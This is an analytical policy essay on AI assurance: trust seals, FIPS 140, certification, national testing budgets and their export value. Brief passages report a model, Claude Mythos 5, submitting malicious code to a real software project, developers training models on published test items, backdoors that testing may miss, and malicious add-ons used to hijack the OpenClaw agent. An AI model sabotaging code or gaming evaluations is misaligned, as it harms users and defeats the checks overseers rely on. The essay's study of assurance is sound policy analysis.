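Holders of AIUC-1 can display a "Trustmark" in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Websites have used similar seals since the 1990s, and there is evidence about how well they worked.

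In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites with trust seals against independent safety ratings, which reflected problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a competing seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

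The explanation is selection, because a dubious site gains a lot from a seal, while one that visitors already trust gains little. The seal probably didn't make any site worse. Suppose 900 sites are honest and 100 are dishonest, and that 10% of the honest sites and 30% of the dishonest ones apply for a seal.

| | Honest sites with a seal | Dishonest sites with a seal | Dishonest share, with seal | Dishonest share, without seal |
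|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer accepts every applicant | 90 | 30 | 25% | 8% |
| Issuer rejects 80% of dishonest applicants | 90 | 6 | 6% | 10% |

In this example, dishonest sites apply for the seal three times as often as honest ones. With no real check, a visitor should therefore trust a site less if it has the seal. The seal is a reason to trust a site more only if the issuer rejects more than two thirds of dishonest applicants. An issuer that earns a fee from each holder has little reason to be that strict. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times, and the company settled.

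AI certificates won't necessarily repeat this. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 both require far more work than those seals did, which should put off some bad applicants. An insurer that has to pay when an agent fails also has a reason to reject weak agents, at least among those it insures. But a buyer can't tell from a list of certificate holders how well certification keeps out bad applicants. She should ask the certifier how many applicants failed, and on which tests, before she gives a certificate any weight in a tender.

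### FIPS 140 and the power of a large buyer

A government can create demand for checks without regulating anyone, by refusing to buy unchecked products. The best precedent is FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules that have been validated against this standard.

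The maker sends its module to an accredited laboratory, which it chooses and pays. The laboratory checks the design and runs tests with known answers. For example, a given key and message have only one correct encryption, so any other output is a failure. The government reviews the laboratory's report before it issues a certificate and adds the module to a public list. This review limits the harm a lenient laboratory can do. In early figures from NIST, testing found security flaws in about half of 164 modules.

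Validation under the programme often takes many months, and a maker that repairs a flaw may need to have the module validated again. An agency may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. A validated module can also be insecure because the standard itself is flawed. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers showed the next year that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, but NIST didn't advise against using it until 2013, and validated products included it in the meantime. In one of them, a version of OpenSSL's software, the tests missed a bug that stopped the generator from working at all. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 could put many more correctly validated modules in doubt.

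Taylor, who set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, wants to use the same approach for AI. CAISI would publish a set of tests for the most capable models, alongside the classified tests of hacking ability the government already plans. It would start with biological defence, child safety and the provenance of AI-made material, where NIST already works with outside experts. Federal agencies would then require each supplier to show which properties had been checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. Taylor suggests trying this in a few purchasing programmes and asking Congress to pay for government engineers to work alongside developers' teams.

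The main alternative Taylor discusses is a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body funded by the leading laboratories. It would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being tested. The objection is sound, although Taylor's company develops AI whose results people can check and could benefit if governments preferred checkable evidence.

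Taylor is less convincing on the danger that public tests would show people what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public too, but their security depends on a secret key. A published test of a language model has no equivalent protection, because a developer can train the model on the questions until it passes. CAISI could publish its methods and some sample questions, then draw fresh questions for each test and release them afterwards so that outsiders could still check how it had reached a result.

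The cryptographic modules tested under FIPS 140 are also easier to assess than an AI service that gives advice. A question about which benefits to claim has no single correct answer, so laboratories would need error margins and trained people to grade the answers. The FIPS 140 precedent fits best where an AI service has an exact requirement, such as refusing any form without a valid approval.

### How early to fix a test

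A common test is most useful to buyers who can't afford to run their own. If three suppliers advertise AI assistants as 97%, 98% and 99% accurate, but each designed its own test, buyers can't tell from those figures which assistant is best. Requiring a common test also creates work for assessors, who now have little. Pratt reports that 52% of workshop attendees at a meeting of specialists in Glasgow named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. When 76 people there chose the most promising remedies, 46% picked legislation.

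Acting early risks putting a weak test into law and leaving it there. EN 18286 took three years and five months to get from the Commission's request to the Official Journal, which is about seven model generations at the pace Taylor gives of one every six months. Suppliers would also spend those years tuning their products to the test. AIUC-1 avoids some of this with quarterly updates, but then certificates from January and October may not mean the same thing, and a private company decides what changes.

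Participants in Glasgow suggested standardising how evaluators carry out an evaluation rather than what it contains. A law could require a named version, a random sample of real cases, questions the supplier hasn't seen, markers the supplier didn't choose and a report of every run. A public body could revise the questions and the pass mark each year. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, such a standard would always produce a measurement of the product. It would depend heavily on competent assessors, and a badly chosen pass mark could still do harm until the next revision.

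Cities can put the same rules in a tender without waiting for that law. Once bids close, the city could draw 1,000 questions from its residents' enquiries, with personal details removed, and put them to all three assistants. The advisers would mark the answers without knowing which company's assistant had written them. A test of this size would usually distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, but not reliably from one of 3%. Marking 3,000 answers would take about 500 hours of advisers' time, or 25 hours per city if 20 cities with the same benefit rules bought together.

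## What governments fund and whether it makes a country more competitive

National governments have started to pay for testing laboratories and for training a new profession of auditors. Twenty cities can share the cost of marking 3,000 answers, but they are unlikely to take on either of these projects together. Governments want to protect their own citizens, and many also hope their countries will sell more AI services abroad or that other countries will adopt their methods.

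There is a good economic case for spending public money on checks. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* identifies four barriers that hold the British market back, and the city with the benefits assistant could run into all of them:

- **Information asymmetry.** The city can't easily tell a careful assessor from a careless one, so it has little reason to pay more for the careful one.
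- **Positive externalities.** A test that one city pays for also helps every other buyer of the same assistant.
- **Uncertainty about the AI market.** An assessor hesitates to build tools for products that may look different in a year.
- **Coordination failure.** Suppliers wait for customers to ask for checks, while customers wait for usable checks to exist.

This is an argument for better domestic checks. The argument that they also make a country more competitive depends on several further claims, which have much weaker support.

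### National programmes and their budgets

Governments pay for testing institutes, help for private assurance firms, shared data infrastructure, open models and research. These are some of the main programmes.

| Country | What it pays for | Amount | Dates | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 | Tests of new models before release; free testing software |
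| UK | AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | Announced September 2025 | Only opening for applications a year later |
| US | CAISI, the federal testing centre | Up to $10 million a year; $28 million requested | 2026 and 2027 budget years | Model tests, but it has stopped publishing its reports |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, for research | S$50 million | From 2022 | Became the national AI safety institute in 2024 |
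| Singapore | SEA-LION, open models for South-East Asian languages | S$70 million | Announced December 2023 | Several generations of models |
| EU | Testing facilities for AI products | Over €220 million | Five years from January 2023 | Sites for health, farming, manufacturing and cities |
| EU | OpenEuroLLM, open models for European languages | €37.4 million | From February 2025 | A research consortium across several countries |
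| China | Trusted data spaces | A target of more than 100 by 2028 | Plan published November 2024 | Pilot projects |
| Switzerland | Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus | CHF 20 million, plus computing time | 2025–2028 | Open models with documented data |

The sums aren't directly comparable, because some are annual, some cover several years and some leave out the cost of computers. They also pay for different things. A testing institute can check many companies' models, while an open model such as Apertus lets outsiders inspect one system thoroughly but doesn't make competing models any easier to inspect.

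China's trusted data spaces let organisations use one another's data under agreed rules, with software that controls and records each use. A hospital could let a company train a model on its scans without handing over copies. The software's records could help settle a claim about a model's training data, as long as the verifier trusts whoever runs the space.

### Britain's plan for an assurance industry

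Britain has the most explicit plan to turn checking AI systems into an export industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that 524 firms make up the British AI assurance market. Their combined gross value added, the value of what they produce minus the value of what they buy in to produce it, was about £1.01 billion in 2024.

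Much of this total comes from non-specialist firms. According to *What is AI assurance*, an explainer from BCS, the British professional body for computing, 84 specialised firms account for about £360 million. The remaining £650 million comes from 440 other firms, and that figure depends on how much of their work is counted as assurance. A 2023 analysis found only 17 specialised firms, so the industry has probably grown fast, though a change in counting methods could explain part of the rise.

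Two forecasts for 2035 rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics estimates that GVA could reach £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even with many of the present barriers in place. That is growth of about 18% a year. DSIT forecasts more than £18.8 billion if the country deals with the barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

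The smaller forecast, £6.5 billion in 2035, doesn't depend on new policy, so reaching it wouldn't show that government spending had helped. The larger forecast assumes wider adoption, so it isn't evidence that assurance increases adoption.

The UK's spending on AI assurance has been small and slow. Its AI assurance fund is meant to pay for research, prototypes and pilots of new ways to check highly capable AI, according to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that the £11 million fund would take applications from the spring of 2026, and that regulators would get £2.7 million to build up their own skills. But techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice from the technology industry's trade association, shows that the fund was only opening for applications in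 September. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026) puts the government's programme of investment in British AI companies at £500 million, about 45 times the size of the assurance fund.

Other parts of the roadmap have moved forward. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched a consortium with BCS in June 2026. Its members are writing a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills an assessor needs, and guidance on what information developers should give assessors. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. techUK points out that the industry still has no agreed standard of competence and no professional body to enforce one.

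The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, but its successor has kept and enlarged the most expensive part of British policy, the AI Security Institute (AISI). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It also adds £60 million to the fund for British AI companies. The roadmap's consortium and innovation fund were still running in the autumn.

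### America's testing centre

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, has an allocation of $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Congress set that sum as a maximum. The wording for 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, gives "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, but only "up to" $10 million of new effort through CAISI.

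The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST officials Gates and Szakal. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorisation would only permit the spending, and a separate bill would have to provide the money.

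CAISI also has problems that more money won't fix. By November 2026 the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed in safety tests. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings.

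### Nguyen's case that assurance pays

In *Assuring Intelligence*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Nguyen makes the fullest argument that such spending increases a country's competitiveness. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system has to justify its choice to a board, an insurer and perhaps a regulator. Independent validation provides that justification, so the buyer will pay more for a validated system.

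Nguyen thinks that China can't easily supply independently validated AI systems. Its government approves AI models before their public release, which speeds up deployment at home. But a European procurement officer can't defend a purchase by pointing to a certificate that colleagues and voters don't recognise. Nguyen therefore expects the market to split, with Chinese systems winning customers who care most about price and independently validated systems selling for higher prices in health, finance, infrastructure and government.

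If allied countries then adopt the same checks, every supplier who wants to sell there has to pass them, and the first country's methods become the norm. Nguyen thinks the United States has about three years to do this, because large companies are choosing their suppliers now and allied governments are finalising their rules.

Nguyen wants Congress to spend around $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation of AI for national defence, health and critical services. The groups that test advanced models now depend mainly on funding from a few philanthropists and from the laboratories they test. Nguyen also wants a voluntary register of AI failures, run by a board separate from the agencies that punish companies, with legal protection for those who report failures.

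The proposed sum is five to ten times CAISI's present allocation and well above even the 2027 request. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the sum would buy about 80 to 330 audits a year if it were spent on nothing else. The sum is small for a national government, but Nguyen doesn't estimate the premium that validated systems would earn, so the article can't show that the spending would pay for itself.

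Its main evidence comes from aviation. American investigators published the causes of crashes, and a protected reporting system collected reports of near misses. Foreign airlines then adopted American safety standards because their insurers and partners wanted them to. American airlines had opposed the reporting rules but later benefited from their safety record.

Aviation shows how open reporting of failures can help an industry. It is weaker evidence that being first brings influence, because the United States also built a large share of the world's airliners and can restrict flights from countries whose safety oversight it judges inadequate. If a country has good AI tests but no such power over buyers, perhaps few others will copy its tests.

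### Does public money improve the checks?

Britain offers the best evidence that government funding can make a country more competitive. AISI's staff noticed the malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted to a real software project, and AISI could afford to replay the incident with several models and publish the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

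Money doesn't guarantee access to models, though. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand one over. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Despite Britain's much larger budget, AISI's testers went 17 days without the access that mattered most to them.

CAISI's example shows that a testing centre also has to publish its results if it is to make a country more competitive. If a centre finds a serious fault and tells only the developer, users may still benefit from the repair. But foreign buyers learn nothing from an unpublished test, so it gives them no reason to prefer the tested product.

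### Do better checks raise trust, and does trust raise use?

In surveys, most people say they would trust AI more if someone checked it, but many already use it without trusting it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents were regular users who were not willing to trust it.

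In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and use was also higher, as the argument predicts. But emerging economies don't generally have stricter checks, so verification is unlikely to explain the difference. People may also come to trust AI because they use it. In countries that were also surveyed before ChatGPT came out, trust fell while use rose.

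The survey relies on self-reports and can't separate cause from effect. It also covers individuals, whereas Nguyen's argument is mostly about institutions with lawyers and insurers. An employee may use a chatbot she distrusts if it saves her an hour, but a hospital board that might have to pay damages has more reason to wait for evidence.

Nguyen's example of this is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread rapidly in January 2026, and within days researchers had found ways to take it over remotely, as well as more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry. Companies have since banned it. This fits the idea that businesses will adopt unchecked products only up to a point, but it is one case, and the bans followed known faults rather than the lack of a certificate.

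Verification is worth funding when it leads people to use good services more and bad ones less. A finance ministry should therefore be careful about making higher trust and use the goal. A test programme that showed a popular assistant to be unreliable would be working as intended even though it reduced both.

### What ISO 9000 did for trade

AI certificates haven't existed long enough for anyone to measure whether they help exports. The closest well-studied precedent is ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards that companies around the world have adopted since 1987. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company works and sets no minimum quality for its products.

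Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers*, followed 140 countries from 1994 to 2004. Countries with more ISO 9000 certificates exported more to their trading partners, particularly if they were developing countries. This may be because foreign buyers have more doubts about suppliers from countries without an established reputation, and so learn more from a certificate.

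Clougherty and Grajek reached different results in two studies of which countries gain from ISO 9000 certification. In *The impact of ISO 9000 diffusion on trade and FDI* (2008), they used data from OECD countries for 1995 to 2002 and found that more certificates went with higher exports from developing countries but had no detectable effect for developed ones. In *International standards and international trade* (2014), they used further statistical methods to separate the effect of certificates on trade from the effect of trade on certificates. They again found that certification increased trade, but the countries that gained most were those that already had many certificates, mainly in Europe. For countries with few, the standard was a barrier because of the cost of complying.

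Certification probably helps trade overall, but who benefits is disputed. If the 2008 result carries over to AI, Britain and the United States have little to gain from certificates, while a company in Kenya or Vietnam might gain a lot. If the 2014 result carries over, countries that adopt certification early could benefit, partly at the expense of those that adopt it late.

*The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American manufacturing plants over eleven years. Plants grew faster after certification, especially where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. Improvements in the plants' operations didn't account for the growth, so buyers seem to have responded to the certificate itself.

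If a certificate raises sales whether or not the product improves, certificate sellers benefit, but the people who rely on certificates may not. A country can then profit from a superficial check, at least until buyers find out.

None of these studies involved a product that changes every few weeks. A factory's quality system stays much the same from one customer to the next, while an AI assistant that handles British benefits well may have no information on Danish ones.

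### How Singapore's cybersecurity labels crossed borders

Singapore is the clearest recent example of a small country whose checks other countries accept. In October 2020 its Cyber Security Agency launched a labelling scheme for internet-connected household devices, such as routers and smart locks. The label has four levels, ranging from the lowest, where the maker has to meet basic requirements such as not shipping every device with the same password, to the highest, where a laboratory tries to break into the device.

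Finland agreed to recognise Singapore's labels in 2021, Germany in 2022, and South Korea later. A device with the Finnish label counts as meeting Singapore's third level, and one with the German label counts as meeting the second. A maker that has passed at the matching level in one country can therefore get the other country's label without repeating the tests. Singapore also led work on ISO/IEC 27404, an international standard for such labels.

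This happened within about five years and without a large home market, which supports Nguyen's view that an early mover can shape norms. But the countries already had a common starting point, because Singapore's basic requirements and the Finnish and German labels all draw on EN 303 645, a European standard for connected devices. Singapore gained influence by being early with a scheme that used requirements written by others, and it might have had none if it had written its own.

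The agreements also don't show that anyone sold more devices. Testing this would require comparing sales of labelled and unlabelled devices in Finland before and after the agreement. A simple comparison of exporters would make the scheme look better than it is, because makers that want to export are the most likely to apply for a label.

Test results for AI should be easiest to recognise across borders when they support narrow claims that mean the same thing everywhere. If a British laboratory confirms that an assistant can't submit a form without a valid approval, a city in Finland can accept that result for the same version with the same controls. The city can't accept a British score for the accuracy of benefits advice, because the Finnish rules are different, but it could reuse the test method and have its own advisers mark the answers.

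Inspect, the British testing software, may spread in a similar way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry standard and give British firms an advantage, since their staff would already know it. The advantage is real but small, because the software is free and engineers abroad can learn it too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want Britain's accreditation body to certify assurance firms for sensitive public work, which would create demand more directly. Government purchases would count as market growth, but they wouldn't show demand from abroad.

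### Compliance costs

Much of the cost of checking an AI system is the same for a small company as for a large one. A $300,000 audit is negligible for a leading AI developer but could take a third of the revenue of a firm that brings in $900,000 a year. A country that requires expensive checks may end up with fewer domestic suppliers and higher prices for its cities.

Nguyen replies that companies pay compliance costs once or at intervals, while a lack of trust gets worse over time. This argument works for a factory but is less convincing for an AI company that changes its model every month, because the company must either pay for new tests or sell a product whose certificate describes an older version.

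Governments can lower this cost, which is the most direct way public spending affects competitiveness. A public laboratory can write a test once for everybody, and a small firm can run its own tests with free software such as Inspect. Cheap automatic checks, such as matching forms to approvals, don't need a laboratory. The £11 million fund would help small firms more by paying for tools like these than by subsidising individual certificates, because the tools would still be available after the money ran out.

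### Chinese models without Western certificates

Buyers don't seem to insist on independent validation. If they did, they would use few Chinese models, but they use many. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that, in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' share overtook that of American developers, at about 17% against 16%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and never use it.

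Nguyen can answer that most of these users are price-sensitive or have little at stake, and the argument implies that Chinese models will succeed with such users. But the boundary between these users and others looks unclear. Western companies such as Groq and Nebius sell access to Kimi K2, a Chinese model. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore has regulatory infrastructure, and Seth and Sankarapu rate its assurance guidance above that of every other country they examined.

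Published weights are part of the explanation. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send customers' data to China, and it can decide when to update. It can also hash the weights to confirm that they haven't changed, test the model privately for as long as it likes, and look for traces of deception in the model's internal activity. The best outside tests for identifying which model is answering also require the weights. With a closed American model, the bank depends on the developer for all of this.

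A model's training data can't be determined from its weights, and testing may never find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Where these are the main concerns, a closed model from a well-audited developer could be the better choice. But anybody can validate an open model, so Chinese models can compete as validated systems too. A Western company could validate one and sell it with a certificate, and customers would then be trusting that company. CAISI's plans for 2027 already include analysing advanced Chinese models. If the weights are public, it can do this without asking the developers.

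### When competition rewards easy checks

Seth and Sankarapu raise the more fundamental objection that national competition may make the checks worse. They describe an "incentive gradient" made up of three pressures: companies want to release products quickly, governments want their national industry to win, and tests of a model's outputs are much easier to run than studies of what happens inside it. Each pressure has its own cause, but all favour quick tests over deep ones. Once a law accepts quick tests as evidence, later laws tend to copy it.

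Suppose two countries each want their benefits assistants to become the regional favourites. One requires a 20-minute automatic test, and the other requires advisers to mark 1,000 answers. The first country can certify fifty products, and its minister can announce them all as successes, while the second certifies two. If foreign buyers see only the word "certified", the country with the weaker check has the advantage.

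The budget documents give the idea some support. Gates and Szakal list the aims of CAISI's proposed increase as faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A centre with those aims has a reason to judge American models leniently. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to the members of Congress who decide on spending, also argues for funding testing because America needs to keep its lead in AI. A foreign buyer might reasonably trust a favourable CAISI report less for that reason, which would defeat the purpose of the spending.

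But Seth and Sankarapu treat the gradient only as a reason to expect the problem to persist, and they don't claim to have proved that competition causes it. Some of their evidence consists of name changes, which are a weak guide to the quality of testing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, CAISI replaced an American institute with "safety" in its name, and the names of successive international summits moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact". After its name change, the British institute carried out one of the most thorough public investigations of a model's conduct so far, and then received more funding.

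Competition could also reward strict checks if buyers can tell them from lax ones. Edelman's work on website seals suggests that they often can't. Publishing failure rates, methods and limits alongside each certificate would help, and so would testing by an institute that doesn't answer to the ministry for exports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could be an "honest broker" here because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. That role would be hard to combine with their other suggestion, that AISI should help British assurance firms win business.

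### What a finance ministry could measure

The number of certificates, the number of tests and the size of the assurance market are the easiest figures to collect but the least informative, because all three can rise while the checks stay poor. Each claim in the argument has a better indicator.

| Claim | Better indicator | Figure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Funding improves checks | Share of deliberately planted faults that funded assessors find; share of results that a second team reproduces | Number of tools funded or tests run |
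| Verifiers get the access they need | Days between a request for access and a useful answer; number of refusals | Number of access agreements signed |
| Buyers use the evidence | Public contracts in which a check changed the winner, the price or the terms | Number of certificates issued |
| Trust follows quality | Difference in use between services that pass and services that fail | Average trust in AI in an opinion poll |
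| Checks bring exports | Foreign contracts in which the buyer accepted the evidence without repeating the test | Total size of the assurance market |
| Other countries adopt the methods | Foreign authorities that accept results, and for which claims | Number of joint declarations |
| Costs stay bearable | Cost of a check as a share of a small supplier's sales | Average cost across all suppliers |

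The ministry also needs to know what would have happened without the money. Taxes are roughly 35% of British national income, so the £11 million fund would pay for itself if it led to only about £31 million of extra GVA. But if the assurance market kept growing at its past rate, it would add almost £190 million in a single year without the fund, so the fund's effect would be too small to detect in the total.

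Comparing similar firms would be more useful. Assessors usually score grant applications and fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out, so firms that narrowly win a grant differ little from those that narrowly miss one. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used such rankings to study American grants for small energy firms and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital.

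If awards averaged £250,000, the British fund would support 44 projects, a small sample for measuring whether grants help firms win foreign customers. Suppose 20% of comparable firms without a grant win a foreign customer within three years. A comparison of 44 funded and 44 unfunded firms would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 47% among the funded firms, but would usually miss a rise to 30%. The ministry could learn more by pooling several rounds of grants, or by tracking outcomes that appear sooner, such as whether a funded tool finds planted faults.

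It should also set its criteria before awarding the first grants, for the same reason that the city and the benefits company agreed on decision rules before opening the records. A claim such as "this fund will make Britain a leader in AI assurance" can't be proved wrong. The ministry could instead commit to the claim that "by the end of 2029, at least ten funded tools will each have found a serious fault that the supplier's own tests missed, confirmed by an assessor with no stake in the tool." Someone outside the department that awards the grants would then keep the list of faults.
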